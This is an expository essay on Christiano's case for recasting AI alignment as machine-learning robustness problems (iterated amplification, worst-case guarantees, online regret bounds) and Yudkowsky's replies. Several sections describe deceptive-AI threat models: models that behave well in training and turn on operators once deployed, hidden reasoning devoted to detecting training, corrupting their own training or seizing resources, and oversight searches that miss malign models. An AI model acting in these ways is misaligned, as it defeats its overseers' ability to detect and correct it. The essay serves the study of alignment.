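# Recasting AI alignment as machine-learning robustness problems

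## Alignment, iterated amplification and three kinds of robustness

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Researchers disagree about what sort of problem it is. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI in the late 2010s, argued that much of it reduces to problems machine-learning researchers already recognise, especially how to make a model reliable on inputs that were not in its training data. A reduction of this kind claims that solving one problem, together with some stated assumptions, would be enough to solve another. Critics from agent foundations, a line of research that seeks a mathematical account of what an intelligent agent is, replied that this reduction requires far stronger guarantees than mainstream robustness researchers look for. Much of the dispute depends on which of three formulas is used to define "robust".

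### Alignment and the overseer

Christiano's side of the argument uses the definition from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), in which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition depends on A's intent. If A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. More knowledge would make A a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise. Nobody has settled what it means for a trained network to try to do something, and the network's training objective is a poor guide, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and few people make that their aim. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI-safety research, he guessed that a failure to align AI would make the future 10% or 20%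 worse in expectation.

Christiano focuses mainly on prosaic AI, meaning powerful AI that developers might build with roughly today's learning methods and no new ideas about how intelligence works. Such a system learns from a signal, which can be labels, rewards, or a verdict on what it did. The overseer is the person or system that gives the verdict during training.

For many tasks, no person can supply a good training signal. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, gives the example of Amazon appointing a robot as chief executive. Amazon has to reward the robot for decisions that help long-run profit, but nobody there can tell which decisions those are. Rewarding something measurable instead can go wrong, because a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

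### One cycle of iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to build an overseer for tasks of this kind. It requires a person, H, and a model, X, which at first answers questions at random.

For example, H cannot identify the largest risks in a hundred-page engineering design alone in a short sitting. We can suppose X has already had some training and can answer simple questions about a page or two.

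1. H breaks the question up. What load does this part assume? What happens if the supplier of that part fails?
2. Several copies of X each answer one of the smaller questions.
3. H reads their answers and composes an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train X on the pair (original question, composed answer), so that the next version of X gives the composed answer directly, with no subquestions.

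In the next round, H works with copies of the improved X and can take on a larger question, such as which of ten designs to build, where answering the previous question is only one step. H with the copies is always somewhat more capable than one copy alone, so the target that X is trained to match keeps improving.

Suppose, as an idealisation, that H always asks ten subquestions and each new model imitates perfectly. The first useful model has absorbed one short piece of human thinking. The second has absorbed H's piece plus ten more, or 11, and the third 1 + 10 × 11 = 111. After n rounds, the total is (10ⁿ − 1)/9 pieces. This is the sense in which Christiano and colleagues hope for a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

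Their experiments tested much less, using five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program in place of the human. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The system needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The paper acknowledges that these results don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

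If amplification works, it produces good answers to train on, but it does not ensure that the trained model is robust, meaning that it keeps giving such answers on inputs unlike any in its training. Because the next overseer contains copies of this model, a flaw in one round can pass into the next.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has chosen to make a model fail. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture, in which the change is invisible to people but makes an image-recognition network classify the panda as a gibbon. Goodfellow et al. attributed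 the weakness to the large number of pixels in an image, because many changes, each too small to matter, can add up to a large change in the output.

Adversarial training is the obvious response. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, add them to the training data with the right labels, and repeat the search against the updated model. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, which is still far from zero.

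### Three objectives

Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small:

E[loss(x)]

Here x is an input drawn from some distribution, such as photographs that people upload, the loss measures how wrong the model is on x, and E means the average over that distribution. A low average loss means good average-case performance. Rare inputs hardly affect it, however badly the model does on them.

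The usual objective in research on adversarial examples is local robustness. In the formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work, an adversary may first add a small change δ to each input:

E[max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ)]

The bound ε defines the threat model, which is the set of changes the adversary may make. Adversarial training tries to reduce the worst-case loss within that bound in two nested steps. An inner search looks for the change δ that most increases the loss on each input x, and an outer step adjusts the model to lower the loss there. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the model. The inner search can miss the worst changes, however, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated points with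 much higher loss than those they found. Verification would close that gap by proving that a property holds for a whole set of inputs, but it needs a precise statement of the property, called a specification.

The alignment argument needs something else, an assurance of no catastrophe at all:

max over x of c(x, π(x)) = 0

Here π is the model's policy, which maps an input x to an action π(x), and c equals 1 if the action is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers every input the system could meet, with no averaging and no restriction to a neighbourhood, so this is a full worst-case guarantee.

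The idea goes back to *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016), which defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once. During training, an oracle, such as a quality-control analyst, inspects records of what the system saw and did, and flags the catastrophic ones. After deployment there is no time to consult the oracle. The oracle should flag a record only if the decision was catastrophically bad and the observations were plausible ones that the system ought to have handled. Christiano also assumes that some policy never produces a flagged record, whatever the environment does. A comment under the essay points out that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle looked only at outcomes, and the environment could do anything computable, some environment would bring about the flagged outcome regardless of the system's actions, so no policy could always avoid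 being flagged. Judging the action together with the input, as c(x, π(x)) does, avoids this problem.

The three formulas don't form a scale from least to most strict. Suppose the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and there are a million equally common inputs. A model that is right everywhere near 999,999 of them and wrong near the last has a local-robustness value of 0.000001, which would be an excellent benchmark result. But if that one error is a catastrophe, the model has failed the no-catastrophe test as completely as one that fails everywhere. Conversely, a model that refuses every request passes the no-catastrophe test but is useless. Christiano therefore measures an algorithm by both the probability of catastrophe and the reward it earns when no catastrophe occurs.

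Daniel Ziegler, who led the adversarial-training team at the research group Redwood Research, told the podcast AXRP in 2022 how his team's goals differed from those of academic robustness research. Academics typically want an image classifier to make no errors when its input is changed imperceptibly. His team wanted to prevent one particular kind of behaviour on every possible input. They also wanted far more "nines" of reliability (99.9% is three nines) than academic benchmarks usually require.

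### When one failure in a million matters

Suppose that a model fails on one input in a million. That is six nines, and by the standards of most software it sounds excellent. If the model makes a billion decisions a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

Its developers would have to bring the failure rate below one in 365 billion to expect fewer than one failure a year. They might not even know they had a problem, because a team that tried the original model on 100,000 random inputs would have about a nine-in-ten chance of seeing no failures. These estimates hold only if the inputs after deployment resemble the ones before it. An attacker who searches for bad inputs, or a change in the world that makes them common, could cause many more failures.

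Whether 1,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If each failure sends a legitimate email to a spam folder, the developers can collect the errors and retrain. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes when we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Average-case performance is then enough. The system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but retraining fixes this before much damage is done.

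The essay also expresses this as a mathematical bound. Over T decisions, the system should fall short of an aligned one by at most a constant times ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can affect the model. The limit on the average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so it is a hundred times smaller after a hundred million decisions than after ten thousand. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this type only for convex loss functions, and those of neural networks are not convex. Christiano thinks, on heuristic grounds, that something similar should hold for neural networks.

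The reasoning breaks when ρ is large. Christiano's everyday example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential street and hits a pedestrian, which no later retraining can make up for. It would be worse still if the system took away the ability to retrain it, by corrupting its own training process or seizing resources from the people in charge of it. The goal in such high-stakes settings is "avoiding even a single catastrophic failure while in deployment", which *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls high-stakes reliability.

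Low stakes do not guarantee safety, though. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change has to happen in thousands of tiny steps. If people cannot understand the steps, a series of harmless-looking decisions can still lead to a very bad outcome. Retraining helps only if the overseer can tell good decisions from bad ones, which amplification is meant to make possible. Ziegler, crediting Christiano, therefore divides alignment into two main parts: providing a good training signal, and making sure that a system trained on it never fails catastrophically.

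### Malign and benign failures

Christiano does not require a model to be free of mistakes, even in high-stakes settings. He distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, such as the panda example, the system does badly because it meets something new and doesn't know how to handle it. Benign failures can be serious, since attackers can exploit them like software bugs, and an incompetent system in charge of something dangerous can kill people. But they do not systematically push the world towards some other goal, and an aligned system can commit them, just as it can buy the wrong fruit.

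In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Ziegler describes one version in which the system behaves perfectly throughout training, then misbehaves once a change in its inputs reveals that it has been deployed. In another, the system fails at random, but so rarely that the failure probably won't appear in training and probably will once the system is heavily used.

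Christiano thinks it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures on every input, but he does hope to rule out malign ones. The function c in the no-catastrophe formula therefore only has to flag outputs that a capable overseer would recognise as catastrophically bad, a much smaller set than all errors. This depends heavily on the overseer, who has to be smarter than the model to spot a harmful plan that looks inoffensive. Christiano is counting on amplification to make the overseer that capable.

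Christiano admits that the distinction between the two kinds is not always sharp. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, a powerful search will find strategies that exploit the error, and a system that was at first only ignorant of what the person wants will end up working competently towards the wrong goal. Christiano hopes, though he calls this highly speculative, to make the distinction clearer by aiming for corrigible systems, roughly ones that help their operators to correct them, instead of systems that act on their best guess at what is optimal.

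## The case for turning alignment into machine-learning problems

Christiano developed the argument for the reduction between 2016 and 2018. He first argued that researchers could usefully work on aligning powerful AI before anyone had built it. He then divided the work into three research problems, one of which was reliability, and tried to show that reliability is easier to achieve than it looks. The last step, which is the most vulnerable, requires an overseer built by amplification to check each new model for malign behaviour before copies of that model join the next overseer.

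### Starting before the technology exists

In November 2016, Christiano put the chance that developers would build human-level AI using known methods at more than 10%, which is high enough for the argument to hold. He noted that for thirty years, learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think.

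He expected such a system to learn mainly by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for what its actions achieve. This works when someone can specify the reward. His example was a company run entirely by software and trained to maximise profit. It would learn to make cheaper widgets and, if it became capable enough, to influence government policy and extort or manipulate people. The shareholders could keep the proceeds as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal. But nobody knew how to train it to represent their interests more broadly, or how to govern a world full of companies like it.

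In 2016, a programmer could already write code that might become a superhuman reinforcement learner, given enormous computing power and a lot of adjustment, but nobody could write the corresponding code for an aligned one. Christiano thought waiting would not help much. Prosaic AI by definition involves no new insight into intelligence, so alignment researchers would not learn what to do from its arrival, though it might make them several times more efficient.

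Not knowing what the eventual system would look like made alignment research in 2016 less productive, but Christiano put a bound on the loss. In the extreme case, every possible design needs its own unrelated alignment method. If the most likely design has probability p, researchers who work only on that design have probability p of working on the right one. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make them at most 1/p times as productive, or four times if p is one quarter, though this bound is only as accurate as the estimate of p. Christiano weighed this against his guess that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times more if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later. Early arrival is also the case in which AI is most likely to be prosaic.

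Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main center of agent foundations research, believed that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that such claims are very hard to establish, because they cover every method anyone might invent. He added that if the claim were true, it would be well worth proving, because society could not catch up on alignment after building prosaic AI and would have to rely on coordination, such as agreements to hold the technology back. He suspected that AI researchers would not seriously discuss such coordination, or move to another way of building AI, until they had strong evidence that alignment was infeasible.

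Research on prosaic alignment is therefore useful if it produces either a method or a proof that no method exists. It is much less useful if years of work produce neither, a possibility that the alignment researcher Rohin Shah later raised.

### Three problems in place of one

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (Christiano, 2017) divides much of the key work into reward learning, amplification and reliability. One of its examples, planning a city, shows what each contributes.

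Reward learning is the problem of giving a system an objective close enough to what people want. Profit is easy to specify, but good urban planning and maintaining law and order are not, because they have no precise definition and take decades to judge. Christiano saw two plausible approaches. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person is trying to do from their behaviour, while learning from human feedback asks people which of several behaviours they prefer. With either, a model could learn to draw up city plans that sound good to people. Both can fail when judging a behaviour correctly depends on knowing how it was produced. For example, a person may not notice that an AI's painting is derivative, even though they would prefer an original one.

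Plans chosen because they sound good to people are no better than human judgement. For a system to learn superhuman planning from results, developers would have to spend billions of dollars testing its ideas. Amplification is meant to avoid this by supplying a more capable judge.

Reward learning and amplification determine how good the training signal is. Reliability concerns how the trained model behaves on inputs for which it received no signal. Christiano expected trouble there partly because deployment changes a system's surroundings in ways that developers cannot simulate beforehand. Deployed systems also share one world, so a change that makes one fail may make many fail together. In his AXRP interview with Filan, he imagined a society in which every human has ten bad employees and the employees do nearly all the work. By the time people notice the problem, the employees may control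 the machinery that people would need to replace them.

If reliability is missing, the other two parts cannot make up for it. A model can learn from a perfect judge and still turn malign on an input that the judge never saw. Amplification makes this worse, because the next judge contains copies of the model. In the earlier idealisation, where H always asks ten subquestions, five rounds add up to 11,111 small pieces of thinking. Suppose that each piece has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being malign. The chance that at least one of them is malign is then about two in three:

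1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^11,111 ≈ 0.67

An overseer who cross-checks the answers might catch a single bad one. But cross-checking works best when errors are independent, and copies of one model share the same flaws, so an unusual input could make them all fail at once.

Reliability is not enough by itself either. A perfectly reliable model with the wrong objective would pursue profit, or whatever other goal its developers had specified, in every situation.

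### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano also set three criteria for a solution, and they explain why he asked for so much more than ordinary robustness.

A secure solution works acceptably even when an adversary controls the environment. Christiano hoped for systems that never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. He did not ask for systems that perform well in every environment, which is impossible. Nobody knows what future adversaries will try, so experiments alone cannot establish that a solution is secure. It also needs an argument for why it works, which is why a worst-case guarantee is demanded.

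A competitive solution adds little cost compared with the best AI that anyone could build by any means. This requirement excludes trivial solutions, such as Christiano's example of building a spreadsheet instead of an unsafe AI. Specifically, he wanted the share of resources spent on alignment to fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. If a developer spends $1 million of a $10 million project on alignment, and later $10 million of a $1 billion project, the share falls from 10% to 1% as he wanted, even though the amount rises tenfold. If safe systems were much less efficient, whoever accepted the largest risk of catastrophe would have the most efficient systems. Only international coordination could then prevent a race, and the more safety cost, the harder that coordination would be.

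A scalable solution keeps working as the underlying learning algorithms improve. Hand-written reward functions probably don't scale, because a stronger learner is better at finding their flaws. In a 2018 discussion thread about his research agenda, Christiano compared what he wanted to a cryptography library. Writing the library takes a lot of work, and so do the first few attempts to scale it up. After that, when computers get faster, users choose a larger security parameter and run the same algorithms. He argued there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment was this kind of task.

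Christiano acknowledged that these demands are severe. He kept them because people who think about future technology can easily conclude that a method will probably turn out fine. It is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how far behind an uncompetitive one would fall. He was open to finding that no method could satisfy all three criteria, but he wanted to understand exactly why before settling for less.

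The criteria also rule out some easy solutions to the reliability problem. Keeping a system out of unfamiliar situations is uncompetitive if rivals don't restrict theirs. Fixing each flaw as it appears takes more and more work as systems improve, and a clean test record is little evidence that a system will withstand an adversary who has not attacked yet.

Hubinger (2020) used similar criteria in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He judged each proposal on outer alignment (whether the training objective is the right one) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). He also split competitiveness into the cost of training a system and how well the finished system performs. Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI, so by 2020 at least one researcher there was evaluating proposals that assumed current machine-learning methods.

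### Why avoiding catastrophe might be easy

Christiano had several reasons for thinking that reliability by these standards was easier to achieve than it looked. It looked nearly hopeless because adversarial examples still often fooled networks trained on such examples.

The guarantee only has to exclude malign failures, and a commenter on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* read the proposal the same way. Christiano also thought that AI-safety researchers were pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model much smarter than its overseer, whereas he counted on amplification to keep the overseer ahead. This helps, but it makes the argument look circular, because reliability now depends on a capable overseer, and the overseer is made of models that have to be reliable.

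The most important reason is that avoiding catastrophe may be a comparatively "easy" property, because a very large set of models could satisfy it on every input. Training could then look for the most useful model within that set. Christiano had in mind the property that the model never picks actions that are well optimised to break the training process. By contrast, a classifier that has to label every slightly altered photograph correctly must get an intricate boundary right everywhere, and Christiano guessed that this takes a bigger network and more data than labelling most of them correctly.

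For example, a model that runs a company's servers could stay well away from the audit logs and the off switch and still do nearly all of its work. Suppose an overseer rates every action from 0, for harmless, to 1, for an irreversible catastrophe. If the model only takes actions that it rates below 0.1, it can underrate an action by as much as 0.8 without causing a catastrophe, even though errors that large would make a classifier useless.

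Christiano stated two conditions for this hope. First, a model that does its task and keeps a wide margin must not be much harder to find than one that only does the task. He asked how much bigger a model must be to behave corrigibly on all inputs. Second, developers must be able to train for the margin, which means telling a model that always keeps it from one that would fail catastrophically on some input.

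The first part has some support. Christiano suggested that an easy property might be one that holds even of a random network, and a random network cannot carry out a clever plan against its operators. But it cannot do anything useful either. As a model becomes more capable, more of the things it could do would be effective sabotage, and the margin might narrow. Christiano had no experiments showing that it would stay wide. In the same thread, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that training could make behaviour conform so closely to what people intended.

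A participant in the thread objected that the margin disappears when the task is important enough. If people use AI to help prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of all the AI's reasoning, and nobody can separate it into a small subproblem. Breaking the task into many small decisions and letting several copies of the AI vote would protect against occasional independent errors, but would do little against a false belief that pushes many decisions in the same direction.

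Another comment attacked the reduction more formally. Christiano's two guarantees, good average performance and no catastrophes, amount to maximising something like

E[f(x, π(x))] − max over x of c(x, π(x))

where f scores how well the policy π does on an input x, and c flags a catastrophe as before. What people want from an AI may not have this shape. If the AI types a program one character at a time, a wrong character matters a great deal while the program still works and not at all once it is already broken. If two copies of the AI have to meet, it does not matter which place each of them picks, only that they pick the same one. In both cases, the value of a decision depends on other decisions, and a fixed score for each decision misses that.

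Christiano accepted much of this. His schemes leave such problems to the overseer, who can score a decision by the difference it makes given everything else, and can choose to penalise the first mistake even when the program is already broken. The catastrophe term is only meant to keep a few decisions from mattering so much that average performance becomes a useless goal. He also pointed out that any decision-maker faces similar difficulties, so they count against his proposal only if some unaligned system handles them better. The dangerous rival would be a system whose long-term planning goes beyond anything its feedback rewarded. Christiano suspected that his proposal could compete with such a system only if the overseer could draw on the knowledge the rival uses to plan.

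### Can each overseer check the next model?

Amplification starts with a simple model that people can trust, and every later model has to be trustworthy too. A human, H, and many copies of the current model, A, form an overseer called Amplify(A), which trains the next model, B. The argument works by induction. If A is free of malign behaviour, and training preserves this in B, then Amplify(B) can safely oversee the model after that, and so on.

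To preserve alignment, Amplify(A) not only judges B's ordinary work but also searches for inputs on which B would behave malignly. The developers then use these inputs for adversarial training. Christiano warned that simply asking the overseer for such an input would not work, and called finding a workable version of the question an important research goal.

A participant in the 2018 thread found a gap in the argument. The induction guarantees that A never behaves malignly and that it performs well on average, but not that it performs well on any particular search. Suppose that training could produce 1,000 versions of B and the search succeeds on 999 of them. The average success rate is 99.9%, but the developers may have trained the one version on which the search fails. The search then finds no problem, and a malign model becomes part of the next overseer. The participant thought the argument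 needed a third guarantee, that the overseer can detect malign behaviour in every model the process could produce and can also detect when a model lacks this ability.

Christiano's answer was to take the average over the tasks that Amplify(A) receives, rather than over a collection of hypothetical Bs. Roughly half of those tasks are repeated requests to verify the current B. If Amplify(A) does badly on that model, it does badly on about half of its work, which lowers its average score.

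B keeps changing during training, however, so the tasks keep changing too. Christiano therefore relied on online guarantees, bounds of the same kind as the one for low-stakes settings, which make no assumption about how the sequence of tasks is chosen. They limit a quantity called regret. Over a sequence of T tasks,

R(T) = (total loss of A) − (total loss of the best model in C)

where C is a class of rival models chosen for comparison. If R(T) grows no faster than √T, the average regret per task again shrinks towards zero. So if C contains any model that does its share of the checking well, A will eventually do almost as well on average, even while B changes.

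Christiano hoped this would turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one. If the search fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are wasted, but B does not necessarily misbehave on 10% of inputs. If the failures were independent, the chance of twenty searches in a row missing a real fault would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

Online guarantees do not ensure that failures are independent, though. The same participant pointed out that if A's regret so far is 1,000 below the permitted limit, A could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without breaking the guarantee. Christiano agreed, and said one would have to run the search 1,001 times, which he expected to be a tiny fraction of the whole training run. But he acknowledged that nobody knows the exact limit, so nobody knows how many searches would be enough.

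Christiano also proposed that once a model seems safe, developers should freeze it and test it for much longer. This makes deployment safer, but it does not help if a model does irreversible damage during training, and his own definition of a catastrophic failure in this discussion includes failures in the lab from which people could never recover.

The participant also worried that A might learn far too slowly for any of this to matter, since the number of rival models in C grows exponentially with their size. Christiano replied that the relevant limits contain two quantities that behave very differently. Ignoring constant factors, the average regret per task is at most about

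√(k log N / T)

where N is the number of models in C, and k measures how many options the learner must try at random before it gets useful feedback. A huge N does little harm because only its logarithm counts. With N = 10¹⁰⁰, k = 10 and a million tasks, the average regret is at most about 0.05 on a scale where the worst loss is 1. If k were also 10¹⁰⁰, no amount of training would be enough.

The difficulty is exploration. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* concedes that in reinforcement learning the regret must in general grow in proportion to T, so the average regret never shrinks, because a learner cannot always find out how a policy it did not follow would have done. Christiano hoped to avoid this by having Amplify(A) demonstrate good answers for A to imitate, so that A would not have to find them by chance, and he noted that exploration is manageable in many practical problems.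 He was content to check this by experiment, because he did not think an adversary would be working against the learner at that point, so "guarantee" in this part of the argument means something looser than a theorem. This surprised the participant, who had expected a provable bound.

An online guarantee also covers only the sequence of tasks that A receives. Christiano acknowledged that a system could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until developers retrained it, so the search has to find the dangerous inputs before the system encounters them in deployment. The participant worried that AI systems might by then be working much faster than people could give feedback. Christiano thought it more likely than not that developers could reduce the human's part to very simple questions or remove it, if iterated amplification works.

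His answer repairs the logic of the induction but leaves open whether the search is "not too hard", in Christiano's phrase, meaning that Amplify(A) can break it into subtasks that a model like A can learn. He accepted that if no model can be trained to certify another as benign, the approach fails regardless of the objection. The premise is also hard to check from the outside, because a weak search that misses every fault will find nothing, and so will a strong search of a safe model.

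### People and money for a recognised problem

The reduction also has a practical attraction, because machine-learning researchers already recognised some of the problems it produces. In the 2017 essay, Christiano described reliability as a problem they understood well but found very difficult, and which was neglected because most of them worked on improving performance. Reward learning was quickly becoming popular. Almost nobody worked on amplification, and he expected that to continue until somebody stated the problem more clearly or produced a convincing demonstration. He believed that alignment research lacked time and labour more than ideas, and that funders could achieve a lot by supporting existing research programmes.

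These remarks suggest a recruitment argument, though Christiano did not spell it out in full. Someone who wants to fund work on worst-case reliability can go to laboratories that already study adversarial examples. That field has trained students, established methods and benchmarks, and reviewers who can judge the work. Someone who wanted to fund amplification in 2017 first had to explain what it was. A recognised problem can therefore absorb money and talent that an unfamiliar one cannot. But Christiano cautioned against assuming that a problem will be solved merely because somebody is working on it.

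The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now describes alignment in similar terms. Its research agenda *Learning Theory* treats it as a learning failure when a model does well on its training loss but acts unsafely elsewhere. It lists possible causes that a learning theorist with no background in alignment would recognise, including a shift in the inputs, an adversary's worst-case prompt and a misspecified reward.

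Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research he hoped to fund, includes worst-case guarantees for learning systems among the directions he thought particularly likely to be neglected. But he expected the money to go to topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning, or to people with unusual backgrounds, although he would not reject a project for being too traditional. This is compatible with the recruitment argument, since a funder looking for neglected work may reasonably leave conventional projects to conventional funders. But it suggests that he was not relying on established robustness research to supply what alignment needed.

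Recruiting machine-learning researchers would also have brought more criticism, which the approach needed. A grant-maker's write-up had tentatively put a 75% probability on the view that "learning to reason from humans", the kind of research Christiano was pursuing, looked more promising than MIRI's work. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals, worried that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had pointed out flaws in it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's.

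The main weakness of the recruitment argument is that recruits might keep pursuing their old research goals. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* concedes that the AI community rarely considered secure, competitive and scalable solutions explicitly, and that most research programmes were very unlikely to deliver them. A robustness researcher who joined the effort would probably go on studying small changes to images unless someone explained why alignment called for a different objective. In a comment under the essay, Shah welcomed work on adversarial training, verification and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), but went further than Christiano. Even if researchers solved every problem they were then working on in these three areas, he wrote, he could not explain how that would make an agent trained by iterated amplification robust.

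## The reply that these problems need guarantees the field does not seek

Eliezer Yudkowsky's doubts were more fundamental than Shah's. He questioned whether training by anything like current methods could deliver the reliability Christiano needed. He made most of his case in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI published in May 2018 with Christiano's answers inserted between the paragraphs. He added to it in a long comment on an FAQ about Christiano's research agenda, which the contributor zhukeepa had posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2018.

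Yudkowsky warned that his criticism might rest on a misunderstanding of the proposal. He complained generally that each answer seemed to make some other difficulty worse, so he could not find one version of the scheme in which all the parts worked together. Late in the discussion, Christiano's best guess was that their disagreement was split roughly equally between two questions. The first was whether people can combine weak AI systems into a stronger one without introducing harmful optimisation. The second was whether anything like gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting it in small steps to lower the loss, can produce a worst-case guarantee.

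### Squiggles

Yudkowsky thought Christiano reasoned as if training a model to do X produces a model that does X. In Yudkowsky's view, training produces a function that mostly conforms to X but has "weird squiggles", where inputs that look typical of the training data break the intended behaviour. Adversarial examples expose squiggles in today's networks. He did not believe developers could remove them with any realistic amount of computing power.

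Even very rare squiggles matter if an AI searches for good options. Suppose it has to choose among a billion plans that a trained model has scored from 0 to 1. The best sound plan scores 0.95, but ten harmful plans score 0.99 because of a quirk in the model. Someone who checks plans at random has a one-in-100-million chance of finding a harmful one with each check, and will conclude that the model is excellent. The AI takes the highest-scoring plan, so it picks a harmful one every time, even without an outside attacker. As Yudkowsky put it, any output that accomplishes a difficult goal is already weird compared with a random output, so a system that does difficult things keeps exposing itself to unusual inputs. He also thought that some squiggles might grow into "daemons", processes inside the network that optimise for a goal of their own.

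Christiano replied that he didn't really know what a squiggle was. He agreed that a model trained on normal inputs will probably fail when a powerful search produces strange ones, but he proposed training the model on the strange inputs that the system itself generates, and continuing to do so as those inputs changed. In the example above, the AI picks a harmful plan, the overseer marks it down, and the developers retrain. If the corrections don't create new errors, ten rounds are enough for the AI to pick the sound plan.

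That works only if people can survive all ten failures. For failures that they could not recover from, even in the laboratory, Christiano relied instead on his hope of a wide margin around catastrophe. But such a margin protects only against errors smaller than it, and an adversarial example can move a classifier from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one. His argument therefore depends on avoiding catastrophe being much simpler to learn than recognising a panda. He also guessed that enough capacity and data would remove adversarial errors from image classifiers, and asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

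Yudkowsky still thought robustness research was worth funding. He wrote that he was cheering on Ian Goodfellow, whose work on adversarial examples had helped to start the field, and would recommend giving him $1 billion if Goodfellow said he could use it productively. But he did not expect Goodfellow to have a competitive form of supervised learning, free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, by the time somebody tried to build general AI out of machine learning.

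### X and only X

Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run it on a thousand scrambled cubes, count the moves, and use the result as a training signal. Yudkowsky imagined a program that passes this test and also manipulates the computer's memory so that the memory emits mobile-phone signals. Developers can easily check whether a program solves the cube, but they want one optimised only to do that, with no harmful extras hidden in it, and nobody can write a simple loss function for this.

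Ordinary benchmarks for image classifiers hardly test for this problem. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so the benchmark can check the whole output, but programs, engineering designs and business plans can contain a lot that a benchmark doesn't check.

The problem also gives careless developers an advantage. A team that only wants X can start training at once, while a careful team first has to solve new basic problems. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years to development, which is a long delay for a method meant to be competitive.

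Christiano's approach excited Yudkowsky because imitation might avoid the problem altogether. If a model copies a trustworthy person exactly, its outputs have only the properties that the person's outputs would have. If the copy is inexact, the protection depends on the kind of error. A copy that is exactly like Christiano but five IQ points dumber is probably still safe. If the copy's outputs are merely close to his by some numerical measure, Yudkowsky expected smart adversarial changes to destroy the protection quickly. If we know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, its outputs could have any property that people can't detect.

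Imitating someone exactly is also harder than doing the job well. A Go program whose games a scholar could not tell apart from those of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be harder to build than one that beats him. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would have to be smarter than any of them.

In the exchange on the MIRI page, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He proposed to solve X-and-only-X in two steps. The first, informed oversight, is to have a smarter overseer judge each action with some insight into the thinking behind it. For example, the model could share its internal weights with a second network that generates explanations. If the model put the phone signals into the program on purpose, the information it has about them is somewhere in those weights, and the second network may be able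 to use it. The second step is to find the situations in which a model would produce bad outcomes, or to show that there are none. For this he had in mind adversarial training, verification and interpretability.

A participant in the discussion of the FAQ described the kind of model these techniques have to catch. It spends 99% of its thinking on doing what its operators want and the other 1%, which is well hidden, on working out whether it is still in training, so that it can turn on them when it is not. Christiano said he had always had this threat in mind. For him, the important question was whether a problematic input, if one exists, is much more likely to turn up in the adversary's search than after deployment.

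He suggested several ways to improve those odds. The adversary could set the model's internal activations directly instead of finding a realistic input that causes them. It could also have an easier target, such as any input that leads to remotely suspicious reasoning in the model, even if the model would not act on it. For verification, his rough idea was to run the model on a range of inputs at once, perhaps by giving it intervals instead of exact numbers. Interpretability might expose the hidden 1% because gradient descent only reinforces what improves performance in training. Any machinery for treachery therefore has to be connected to machinery that is active on the training data, and researchers can start looking there.

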